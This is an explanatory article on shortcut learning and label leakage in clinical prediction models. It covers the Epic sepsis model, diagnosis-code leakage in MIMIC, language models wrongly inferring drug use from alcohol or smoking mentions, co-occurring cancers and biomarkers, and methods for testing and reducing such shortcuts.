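| Before the first order for a blood culture or lactate test | 0.49 |
| Before the first of all four orders | 0.47 |

The 0.87 figure includes predictions made after patients already had sepsis, so it has little bearing on early warning. Before the first order, the model ranked patients no better than chance, and its alerts at the hospital's threshold did about as well as choosing patients at random. By that point, they had flagged 20% of the sepsis cases, and only 5% of the flagged patients went on to have sepsis.

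Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because predicting earlier is harder and the model had less information, not because of the shortcut. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The model still did worse before treatment when Kamran and colleagues compared stays with similar amounts of data, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose.

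They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If the harder task accounts for that drop of 0.09, and for the same amount of the Epic model's drop of 0.15, then the Epic model's use of orders might explain the remaining 0.06 or so. This estimate is rough because the comparison model is not the Epic model retrained without orders, and its nursing scores may themselves reflect a nurse's worry.

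Using the highest score may also lower any model's AUROC when the cut-off is early. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, so many had only a few scores before the cut-off. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, and some had days in which to reach a high score by chance. This could help explain why an AUROC was below 0.5.

Other hospitals have also found the original model weak. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65, from studies with 922,754 patients or visits in total. In two county emergency departments in 2023, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a median lead time of 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review reported Epic's response to the Michigan study in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles,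 study finds*. Epic said that several organisations had used the same model with different workflows and had published on its benefits for patients. Even a late alert could benefit patients, since it might remind a busy team to finish a treatment it had started, but that would not make the model an early warning.

### The updated sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. For predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. For predictions made before the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a body-fluid culture, the range was 0.80 to 0.90,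 and no site lost more than 0.03. The original version scored lower at every site.

Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that researchers must measure performance before clinicians recognize sepsis separately for each model and cut-off, because they cannot infer it from the overall score or from an earlier version of the model. This seems right, and it also counts against the assumption that every accurate sepsis model is copying the doctors.

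The result is limited, though, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. It therefore left out any patient whose sepsis the clinicians missed entirely, and an early warning would matter most for these patients. Moving the cut-off earlier does not solve this, because the definition of a case still depends on the clinicians' response.

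The model was also in use during the study. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders could help the patient count as a confirmed case. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original version.

On Epic's advice, the researchers also discarded scores from the first hour of care for patients without a blood count result, and they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. Among the remaining patients, staff would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours.

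### What the choice of cut-off assumes

Removal by time assumes that the chosen order marks the moment when clinicians recognised the problem. But a doctor may worry for some time before writing anything down, and meanwhile ask for more frequent checks of pulse and blood pressure. Predictions from that period count as early even though the doctor's suspicion has already influenced the inputs.

The cut-off can also be too early. Some hospitals order lactate tests as routine screening, before anyone suspects sepsis. If the cut-off falls at such an order, the evaluation excludes predictions that could have given doctors new information.

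The time at which a patient meets the formal sepsis criteria is usually a poor proxy for when a clinician recognizes sepsis. In the survey behind *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patients met Sepsis-3, the definition that Wong and colleagues used. A model could therefore flag sepsis several hours before a patient meets the criteria and still be later than an attentive clinician.

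The Michigan results show how much the choice of cut-off can matter. If Kamran and colleagues had used only the order for fluids, they would have seen the AUROC fall from 0.62 to 0.61 and might have concluded that the model hardly relied on clinicians. But that cut-off removed very little, because fewer than a third of the sepsis patients had an order for fluids and the median order came four minutes after the patient met the criteria.

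Yang and colleagues recommend fixing the cut-off in advance and repeating the analysis with other plausible ones, such as the first note that mentions a suspicion, the first relevant test or the first treatment. They also warn against treating the fall in the score as the amount clinical judgment contributed. An earlier cut-off also changes which patients and predictions remain, how common the outcome is among them and how far ahead the model has to predict.

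Deleting the orders from the inputs does not fully solve the problem either, because which tests a patient had can reveal the same information. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model whose developers filled in missing laboratory values before making predictions. They acknowledge that doctors often order the tests because they suspect a problem, and that the model's inputs still partly revealed which patients had which tests.

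Clinicians' decisions can still be legitimate and useful inputs. If a hospital wants to know which patients already being treated for sepsis are most likely to die, it makes sense to include their treatment orders. The orders become a shortcut when someone presents the resulting score as evidence that the model can warn doctors before they suspect sepsis.

### Diagnosis codes from the same stay

A time cut-off requires reliable timestamps, and some entries have none. In the MIMIC-IV database, trained staff assign the diagnosis codes for a stay after reading the signed notes. The database gives only the final list, not when each diagnosis became known. Using these codes to predict an outcome during the same stay is therefore leakage in the ordinary sense.

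Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed how large the effect can be by training three standard models to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions from 180,640 patients, and 2.0% of the admissions ended in death. The AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. All three scored higher than published models that also used laboratory values, drugs and other entries from the same database.

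The most important codes explain why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98. Brain death is practically the outcome. The palliative care code often records the clinicians' judgment that the patient would not recover. So does the code for a do-not-resuscitate order, which was the most important input to XGBoost.

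Less obvious codes may work the same way. XGBoost's 17th most important input was a superficial injury to the cornea, which is rarely dangerous. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff may record such minor problems mainly when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code signals low risk.

The researchers divided the data by date of admission and kept patients in the training set out of the test set. This is stricter than randomly splitting admissions, but it could not expose the fault because the test records contained the same hindsight as the training records. The study does not show how much of the AUROC came from hindsight. Some codes, such as those for diabetes or high blood pressure, describe conditions that doctors would have known about on the first day. A reference model limited to those codes would have shown how well they predict death on their own.

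The practice is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, starting with those that had the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes as inputs, even though the documentation of both databases warns against it. The review did not measure how much the codes raised each of the 37 studies' scores, and it is not direct evidence about private hospital data.

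Keeping only codes flagged as present on admission can still include conditions that were discovered later. Coders add the flag after they have assigned the code, so it describes what was true at admission, not what anyone knew then. Ramadan and colleagues recommend selecting entries by the time the record system stored them. In a database without such times, codes from earlier admissions are safer.

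### Two audits from 2026

A single input can cause the same problem. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) audited their own earlier model, which represents an intensive-care stay as a network of measurements. The model was meant to predict whether a patient would later die in hospital, using information available 48 hours after admission to intensive care. They found that its inputs included the total length of the intensive-care stay. An entry of 14 days would have revealed at hour 48 that the patient would stay in intensive care for another 12 days, and longer stays are associated with death.

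They removed this input and made several other changes, including a better way of representing each kind of measurement. The new version reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.900 across different periods of MIMIC-IV, slightly below that of a standard model built from decision trees. Because they made these changes together, comparing the old and new scores would not isolate the effect of the leak.

Errors in the labels can mislead as much as errors in the inputs. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, audited a dataset of 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 patients, with labels for eight diagnoses such as pneumonia and fractures. They traced the labels back to the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV and found that the dataset's creators had taken them from one admission per patient and copied them to all of that patient's images. Only 36.0%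 of the images carry labels from their own admission, while 31.9% carry labels from an earlier admission and 32.0% from a later one. A model's prediction of pneumonia could therefore be counted as correct even if the patient caught pneumonia months after the X-ray.

The copied label is often still correct. When Bui and colleagues rebuilt the labels from each image's own admission, at least one of the eight changed for 36.8% of the images. The labels were also unreliable because they came from keyword searches of the code titles. Only 11.1% of the patients labeled with tuberculosis had a diagnosis of it. The others had codes such as a reaction to a skin test or a history of the disease.

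The dataset also had one set of clinical values per patient, such as age and heart rate, attached to each of that patient's images. Hardly any two patients had the same values, so the values could identify the patient. With a random split of the images, 76.9% of the test images belonged to patients who also appeared in the development data. A lookup table that copied the label of an earlier image with identical values scored 0.717 on F2, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to finding cases than to avoiding false alarms. The best trained models scored 0.737. Models that used only the clinical values scored 0.930 on patients who were in the development data but 0.322 on new patients, for whom labelling every image positive would have scored 0.335.

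## When one condition stands in for another

Even when no clinician has recognised the problem, a model can take a similar shortcut by detecting a different condition that often accompanies the target. For example, people who drink or smoke are more likely than others to use drugs, two cancers can share risk factors, and some genetic changes tend to arise in the same tumours. Such a model will be right when the two conditions occur together but wrong about patients who have only one.

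### Drug use in social histories

A clinical note often includes a short social history, which covers the patient's work, housing and use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs. Language models can turn this text into structured data. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately these models extract drug use from notes in MIMIC-III. Annotators had already marked each mention of a substance and whether the patient used it currently, in the past or not at all.

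The models first had to find any words about drugs and then choose among current use, past use and none. One sample note describes a patient who occasionally drinks alcohol and denies using illicit drugs, so the correct answer for drugs is "none". The task is to report what is written in the note, so the patient's drinking shouldn't affect the answer, although it would be a reasonable clue if the task were to estimate the patient's risk of drug use.

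Sakib and colleagues measured the false-positive rate:

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

FP is the number of patients without recorded drug use whom the model labelled as current or past users, and TN is the number it correctly labelled as non-users. They chose this measure because a false record of drug use can stigmatise patients and affect their care.

Their main model was Llama-3.1-70B, a general language model from Meta. The table gives its false-positive rates, with patients grouped by whether their notes record alcohol use or smoking. The groups without a habit include patients whose status is unknown.

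| Setting | Alcohol use | No alcohol use | Smoking | No smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 29.8% |
| Instructions only, alcohol mentions deleted | 55.2% | 25.2% | 54.9% | 22.9% |
| Instructions only, smoking mentions deleted | 64.1% | 23.9% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| Three worked examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.4% | 18.0% |
| Up to eight worked examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 30.2% | 20.0% |
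| Warning not to infer one habit from another | 40.7% | 5.4% | 29.6% | 11.2% |
| Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 25.9% | 10.7% |

These groups overlap because many drinkers also smoke. The published percentages are consistent with 367 notes without drug use, 86 of which record both smoking and drinking, so we can separate the groups by subtraction. Given only instructions, the model wrongly reported drug use in about 19% of notes with neither habit, 47% with smoking alone, 56% with alcohol alone and 73% with both.

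Deleting the alcohol mentions at test time lowered the rate among drinkers from 66.2% to 55.2%, so the mentions caused some of the errors. But the rate among non-drinkers also fell, and the gap between the two groups narrowed only from 37 percentage points to 30. Smoking mentions can't explain all of the remaining gap, because the rate was still about 41% among patients who drank but did not smoke.

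Drinkers' notes may differ in other ways, for instance by discussing drugs less clearly. The deletion may also have left misleading text behind. In the sample note, the annotation for alcohol covers only the word "alcohol". Deleting it would leave a patient who "occasionally uses" something unnamed, which sounds like drug use. Some error rates rose after a deletion. When Llama had three worked examples, deleting the alcohol mentions raised its error rate among non-drinkers from 11.7% to 16.2%.

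Better prompts reduced the errors more than deleting the mentions did. Giving the model worked examples and asking it to reason step by step roughly halved the original error rate among drinkers. With this prompt, the same subtraction gives a rate of about 2% in notes with neither habit, but the rate was still 35% in notes with both. Of the 64 remaining errors, 61 concerned patients who drank, smoked or did both.

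Sakib and colleagues do not report how many drug users the model missed with each prompt. A prompt that makes a model less likely to report drug use for any patient would also lower the false-positive rate, so these figures cannot show whether the model was reading the notes more accurately.

Training a smaller Llama model on similar notes also reduced its rate of false reports of drug use, from 73.1% to 32.4% among drinkers and from 37.4% to 12.2% among non-drinkers. A version of Llama adapted to medicine did worse than the general one when both had three examples, wrongly reporting drug use for 66.9% of drinkers. Alibaba's Qwen-72B wrongly reported drug use for 53% of both smokers and non-smokers, so smoking does not explain its errors.

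The study also found that, with instructions only, Llama's rate among drinkers was higher for men (71.2%) than for women (53.7%). The percentages are consistent with a group of only 41 women, though, and Qwen's rate was higher for women. All the models date from 2024 and have open weights, so newer systems may make fewer of these errors.

### Pancreatic and ovarian cancer

Sakib and colleagues could see the co-occurring condition in the text and delete it. But in a long sequence of diagnosis codes, it may be unclear which entries a model used to infer the target, or which other disease those entries also predict.

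Pancreatic cancer is rare, so a model that selects people for further tests needs high *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Otherwise, most of the people it sends for tests will not have the disease. *Diagnostic Risk Prediction Models for Upper Gastrointestinal Cancers*, a systematic review, describes a model by Placido and colleagues that uses demographics and diagnosis codes. Its AUROC was 0.83 six months before diagnosis and 0.71 three years before.

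In *Mitigation of outcome conflation in predicting patient outcomes using electronic health records*, Reincke and Aghaeepour used an independent group of 2.3 million patients to test a leading model that predicts pancreatic cancer from sequences of disease codes. The model maintained its performance, but its scores were also correlated with ovarian cancer. The researchers suggest that confounders, in this case factors that link the two diseases, caused this correlation.

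In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 patients will develop pancreatic cancer and another 100 will develop ovarian cancer. A code for abdominal pain appears in the records of 80 patients from each group and of 9,840 others. A model that uses only this code has an AUROC of 0.85 for pancreatic cancer, but it cannot distinguish pancreatic from ovarian cancer.

Training on a single outcome does little to teach the model the difference, because a woman with ovarian cancer is labeled negative, just like a healthy person. Suppose the model gives her a 0.8% risk of pancreatic cancer, the average for all patients with the pain code. The loss for her record is −ln 0.992, or about 0.008. A perfect prediction would reduce the loss by only that amount, and there are only 100 such women among 100,000 patients.

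Reincke and Aghaeepour tested their explanation in a clinical simulation, where researchers can specify the factors that link two diseases. Nobody knows all of those factors in real records. In the simulation, these confounding factors reduced the specificity of models that predicted a single outcome.

They also trained a *multi-class* model, which predicts several types of cancer at once. In the usual design, such a model gives each outcome k a score z_k and converts the scores into probabilities:

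q_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If the woman in the invented example has ovarian cancer and the model gives it a 0.1% chance, the loss is 6.9. Raising that chance to 0.8% lowers the loss to 4.8. Training now strongly pushes the model to predict ovarian cancer when she has it. It also pushes the model to learn what separates the two cancers, since the logarithm of the ratio of the pancreatic to the ovarian probability is the difference between their scores, z_P − z_O. Abdominal pain adds equally to both scores and cancels out, so only entries that favour one cancer over the other affect the ratio.

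In both the real data and the simulation, the multi-class model was better than the single-outcome model at telling cancer types apart, without losing performance. With unlimited data and ideal training, though, a single-outcome model would already give the correct probability of pancreatic cancer, and adding other cancers could not improve it. The gain probably comes from what the multi-class model learns when cases are scarce.

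Seeing several probabilities can also help a doctor, even if none becomes more accurate. In the invented example, pain raises the risk of each cancer from 0.1% to 0.8%. A doctor who sees only the probability of pancreatic cancer might test for that cancer alone, whereas a doctor who sees both would know that the two are equally likely given the record.

A pancreatic cancer score that correlates with ovarian cancer is not necessarily wrong. Some people may have a high risk of both diseases, and early symptoms can be too vague to tell the two apart. A multi-class model can distinguish only the outcomes it was trained to predict. If it covers cancers but not inflammation of the pancreas, it may still confuse that inflammation with pancreatic cancer.

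### Mutations on tumour slides

Pathologists examine thin slices of a tumour under a microscope, and laboratories can test the same tumour for mutations that affect the choice of treatment. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict these mutations from images of the slices, which could save the cost of a separate test. The models take images as input rather than entries in a clinical record. The correlation is between biomarkers, measurable features of a tumour whose laboratory results serve as the correct answers in training.

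One such pair is mutations in BRAF, a gene that helps control cell growth, and *microsatellite instability* (MSI). A tumour has MSI when its cells fail to repair copying errors and its short, repeated stretches of DNA change in length. BRAF mutations often occur in tumours with MSI, and models can detect MSI well from slides. The review *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* cites a pooled analysis of 30 studies in which models detected 90% of tumours with MSI and correctly classified 86% of those without it.

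Suppose, with invented figures, that 160 of 1,000 bowel tumours have MSI. BRAF mutations are present in 80 of these and in 40 of the other 840. A model that detects MSI perfectly but uses no other information about BRAF would have an AUROC of 0.79 for BRAF mutations across all the tumours, but 0.5 within each group, with or without MSI. If it labelled only the tumours with MSI as BRAF-mutated, it would be wrong about 80 of them and would miss the 40 mutated tumours without MSI.

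*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, a study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, looked for such shortcuts. The title is taken from the University of Warwick's announcement, *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*. According to the cancer education charity ecancer, the researchers analysed more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer and compared several leading methods.

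Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested the models within narrower groups, such as tumours with MSI or high-grade breast cancers. Every tumour in the MSI group has the companion feature, so detecting it no longer helps a model identify which tumours have BRAF mutations. The press accounts do not report the size of the drop, so it is unclear how much of the original accuracy depended on the companion features.

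The models reached just over 80% accuracy on certain biomarkers, while tumour grade alone reached about 75%. Pathologists already grade tumours routinely, based on how abnormal they look. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author of the study, argues in ICT&health's *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts* (2026) that a model has not advanced the field unless it adds information beyond the grade. However, similar accuracy does not prove that a model relies on grade, since two predictors can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Testing the model among tumours of the same grade is more informative.

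The findings complicate earlier claims about BRAF. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* compared six kinds of model on bowel cancer slides and tested them on a large outside group of patients. It reported "clinical-grade" performance for MSI and BRAF but insufficient performance for mutations in KRAS, NRAS and PIK3CA. The review of colorectal biomarkers repeats this conclusion. The models may have done better on BRAF partly because they detected it indirectly through MSI, although BRAF mutations may also have visible effects of their own.

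Testing at another hospital does not rule out this shortcut. A metal token on an X-ray stops being informative at a new site, but BRAF mutations and MSI occur together for biological reasons, so a model can use the pairing there too. The model's accuracy may still change with the mix of patients. In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, the share of tumours with MSI ranged from 7% to 35% between cohorts. If the other rates in the invented example stayed the same, the pure MSI detector would have an AUROC of 0.70 at 7% MSI and 0.81 at 35%.

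That study also trained one model to predict many biomarkers, and this model did better than single-target models for some of them. But predicting several targets together may not separate BRAF from MSI the way a multi-class model can separate two cancers, because a tumour can have both biomarkers and the same visual features can help predict both.

Fayyaz Minhas, who led the Warwick group, warns against replacing molecular tests with current models. The researchers still see uses for the models in screening and in selecting patients for further testing. Relying on MSI as a shortcut may be acceptable for these purposes if a laboratory test follows, but tumours that the model wrongly rules out might never get that test.

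### Why overall accuracy hides the pairing

An overall AUROC is an average over all the patients without the target. If researchers divide these patients into groups, then

AUROC = Σ π_k AUROC_k

Here π_k is the share of these patients in group k, and AUROC_k is the AUROC when only that group is used as the comparison. In the invented cancer example, women with ovarian cancer make up 0.1% of the patients without pancreatic cancer. If the model learned to rank every pancreatic case above every ovarian case, AUROC_k for that group would rise from 0.5 to 1, but the overall AUROC would rise by just 0.0005.

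The companion condition was much more common in the social histories and the tumour samples, but an average over all patients could still hide the errors it caused. In all three studies, researchers found the dependence by looking at cases without the usual pairing: drinkers and smokers with no recorded drug use, people with ovarian rather than pancreatic cancer, and tumours with MSI but no BRAF mutation.

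The same effect appears in laboratory records when researchers combine patients with different diseases. The model in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* had an AUROC of 0.73 for metastatic disease across all test patients, but only 0.61 among the 182 with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and 0.64 among the 208 with ovarian cancer. One code for cancer that had spread to the respiratory or digestive organs applied to 27.5% of the ovarian group but 1.2% of the myeloma group. Recognising the type of cancer would therefore improve the overall ranking, even if the model could not tell which patients with the same cancer were at greater risk.

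## Removing correlated inputs from test patients

An average score over all patients can hide a model's errors on unusual pairings, so researchers need tests that target those pairings. Four such tests need no change to the trained model. Researchers can remove the correlated input from the test patients' records, score the model only on patients who never had that input, or build a test set in which the correlation is reversed. They can also train a second, simpler model on the suspected shortcut alone and compare its score with the full model's.

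In the invented example, patients with disease D usually take drug C and often have finding M. The table gives the AUROC of a model that uses only C, a model that uses only M, and a model that makes the best possible use of both.

| Test patients | C only | M only | C and M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with full records | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| All, with C hidden | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only those without C | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
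| A set with the correlation reversed | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

In the reversed set, half the patients have D, but only 5% of those on the drug do. The top row also shows the result of the shortcut-only test, in which a model given only C reaches 0.94, close to the full model's 0.98.

The model in the last column estimates risk for the original 10,000 patients as well as any model could. It still loses 0.18 when researchers hide C, and it ranks most pairs wrongly in the reversed set. These tests can show that a model depends on an input, but a good model sometimes should depend on that input.

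### Hiding the input

At test time, researchers delete an entry from patients' records and compare the model's predictions for those patients before and after. The result depends on how the model handles the missing entry.

If C is truly absent, a patient with finding M has a 7.3% chance of D (70 of 960). If C is only hidden, the patient may or may not be taking the drug, and the right answer is an average over the two possibilities:

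P(D | M) = P(C | M) P(D | M, C) + P(no C | M) P(D | M, no C)

With the example's numbers, this is 0.4 × 98.4% + 0.6 × 7.3% = 43.75%, or 700 of the 1,600 patients with M. A model that treats a blank as "no" instead outputs the probability for patients with M whose withheld input is known to be "no".

The AUROC does not reveal this error, because both calculations rank patients with M above the rest and differ only in the size of the risks. With C hidden from all 10,000 patients, a model that reads blanks as "no" would predict 148 cases of D instead of 1,000. If a hospital tested everyone with a risk above 20%, it would test 1,600 patients and find 700 cases using the correct risks, but would test nobody using the faulty ones.

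A plain list of codes cannot distinguish the two situations, because it contains only what somebody entered. Models trained with masked codes have a marker for hidden entries, but if researchers put it only where C used to be, the markers reveal which patients had an entry there.

*Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026) describes a diagnostic program that reports how much of the relevant evidence it had, separately from how well that evidence fits each disease. The separate figure shows when patients with similar scores had very different amounts of evidence. Values missing from real records can also be informative. Yadav et al. (2017) point out in *Mining Electronic Health Records* that a clinician's decision not to order a test suggests that the condition is absent. For a patient whose record is naturally incomplete, the correct risk estimate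 may therefore be neither 7.3% nor 43.75%.

Removing one symptom at a time can show whether a prediction depends on just one of them. In *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, Ahmed (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to choose among 24 diseases from short descriptions of symptoms. Ahmed then wrote four new descriptions and deleted one clause at a time. Without the clause about silvery scales, the probability of psoriasis fell from above 99.99% to 0.12%, and the model switched to impetigo, a skin infection, with 99.59% confidence. Without the clause about painful, swollen joints, the probability of arthritis fell from 98.69% to 8.18%. In the descriptions of asthma and malaria, no single deletion changed the probability by more than 0.02 percentage points.

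Silvery scales are a characteristic sign of psoriasis, so a model can reasonably rely on them heavily. The model's near-certainty about impetigo after they were removed is more worrying. The patient description then included only an itchy, cracked and bleeding rash, and Ahmed notes that a clinician would probably keep several diagnoses open.

The asthma and malaria results do not show that the model ignored the deleted clauses, because the remaining clauses could support the same diagnosis. Removing one input at a time generally has this weakness when inputs are correlated.

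The evidence is also limited, because Ahmed tested only four descriptions and no clinician checked which symptoms were defining. Simple linear models based on word counts reached 98.75% accuracy on the same benchmark, compared with 95.42% for the large model. A few distinctive words may be enough to solve most of these cases.

When several inputs carry overlapping information, researchers can remove them together. *ShifaMind* (2026) presents a model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical notes. For each diagnosis, the researchers masked the five medical concepts most strongly correlated with it in the training notes. The predicted probability fell more than in a control in 631 of 917 comparisons (68.8%), compared with about half expected by chance.

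The masking matched words, so it would hide "fever" but could miss a paraphrase such as "temperature of 39.5". It also masked negated mentions, which turns a recorded absence ("no fever") into an unknown. The study treats sensitivity to these concepts as a good sign, because a coding model should respond to the evidence for a diagnosis. If the concepts merely tended to occur alongside the disease, the same result would suggest a shortcut.

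Hiding a whole category of information removes even more of the overlap. *MedClarify* (2026) reports such a test on a language model that diagnosed patients from written cases. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory findings, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination. These drops are not evidence of a shortcut, because doctors would also make more mistakes without laboratory results, which they use to settle questions that symptoms leave open.

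### Scoring only patients who lack the input

Researchers can avoid artificial blanks by scoring the model on patients whose records never contained the input. In the invented example, a model that relies on C alone cannot rank these patients, while one that learned to use M still reaches 0.80.

This test uses only 100 of the 1,000 cases, so the estimate is less precise, and the disease is nine times rarer than in the full data. Patients who have D but don't take the usual drug may also differ from other patients with D. Some may be newly ill and others may have a mild form, and the finding M could be less common among them. In that case even a model that ignores the drug would score worse. Running a second model on the same patients helps, because both are then tested on equally hard cases.

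The opposite mismatch is a patient who has the input but not the outcome. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, compares two rates. One is how often the model predicts the associated label when the cue is present but the label is wrong:

r_present = P(ŷ = k | cue present, y ≠ k)

Here ŷ is the predicted label, y is the correct label, and k is the label that usually occurs with the cue. The test compares how often the model predicts k when the cue is present and when it is absent. If the rate is significantly higher when the cue is present, the model may be relying on the cue as a shortcut.

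The best possible model in the invented example would fail this check. With a 50% threshold, it wrongly flags all 100 patients who take C but don't have D, and it flags none of the patients who don't take C. UNMASK uses the comparison only as a first screen, before a test with altered texts, which seems appropriate.

A related method scores the model only on cases that a simple rule gets wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge the failures of AI agents, warns that this counts only the model's gains over the rule. The full comparison is

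accuracy of model − accuracy of rule = gains − losses

Losses are the cases that the rule gets right and the model gets wrong. In the invented example, the rule "C means D" is wrong for 200 patients. The rule "M means D" is right for 160 of those 200 (80%) but wrong for 1,160 patients whom the first rule classifies correctly, so it makes 1,000 more mistakes overall.

### Reversing the correlation

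A harsher test uses patients among whom the usual pairing is rare. Researchers choose test cases so that the correlation found in the training data disappears or reverses, then compare the model's scores across the test sets.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, studied shortcuts in three sets of images. The first set was chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and the possible shortcut was the patient's sex. The researchers selected training images so that 95% of the men and 5% of the women had an effusion. They then tested on a balanced set, in which sex and effusion were unrelated, and on a reversed set, in which only 5% of the men had an effusion. The second set was eye scans, where the task was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) and the shortcut was a noise pattern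 the researchers had added. The third set was handwritten digits, with stroke thickness as the shortcut.

| Training method | Chest X-rays, balanced | Chest X-rays, reversed | Eye scans, balanced | Eye scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
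| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The ordinary chest X-ray model's AUROC of 0.46 on the reversed set is slightly worse than chance, but a model that detected only sex would score 0.05 on that set and 0.5 on the balanced one. The ordinary model had also learned something about effusions, but its use of sex cancelled out the benefit on the reversed set.

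Rebalancing means showing the model the rare combinations more often during training. In adversarial training, the model earns a penalty if a second classifier can tell the patient's sex from its representation. The last three methods split the representation into a part z₁ that predicts the disease and a part z₂ that predicts the shortcut. Two of the three work only by penalising any statistical dependence between the parts:

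Loss = L_cls + λ D(z₁, z₂)

L_cls is the ordinary prediction error, D measures dependence and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The measure can be distance correlation or an estimate of *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. Penalising distance correlation hardly helped with the chest X-rays without rebalancing. Penalising mutual information worked well on its own, but training on the chest X-rays took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

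Rebalancing alone did nearly as well on the reversed X-rays, but it left more of the shortcut in the representation. A simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from z₁ with 67% accuracy, compared with 85% after ordinary training and 54% after the combined method.

Müller and Berens also varied the training correlation up to 98% while keeping the test correlation at 5%. On the digits, the methods helped little until the correlation exceeded 85%. The gain in AUROC over ordinary training was about 0.05 to 0.10 for most methods at 95%, and 0.25 to 0.30 for the best at 98%. On the eye scans, gains appeared at around 90% and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%. On the chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. The largest gains were possible only because ordinary training did so badly at high correlations.

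A second study found bias at much weaker correlations. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, worked with images made by sending laser pulses into the calf and recording the resulting sound waves. The task was to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs. The images came from two devices of the same model. From a pool of patients and healthy volunteers, the researchers drew training sets of 96 people at nine levels of correlation between device and disease, which they measured with the phi coefficient:

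φ = (N₁d N₂h − N₂d N₁h) / √(N₁ N₂ N_d N_h)

N₁d is the number of diseased people scanned on device 1, N₂h is the number of healthy people scanned on device 2, and so on. When half the people are diseased and half were scanned on each device, φ = 2p − 1, where p is the share of people scanned on device 1 who are diseased. The 95% correlation in the chest X-ray experiment corresponds to φ = 0.90.

The models were clearly biased even when only 62.5% of the people on one device were diseased (φ = 0.25), and at φ = 1 they relied on the device completely. Bender and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the device being much easier to detect than the disease. A network could identify the device perfectly (an AUROC of 1.0), even after the researchers had corrected the images for known artefacts, but its AUROC for the disease was about 0.77. This fits the simplicity bias of neural networks.

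The study also offers a way to vary the correlation at test time without finding new patients. The researchers measured the detection rate separately on each device and then reweighted:

TPR(φ) = ((1 + φ)/2) TPR₁ + ((1 − φ)/2) TPR₂

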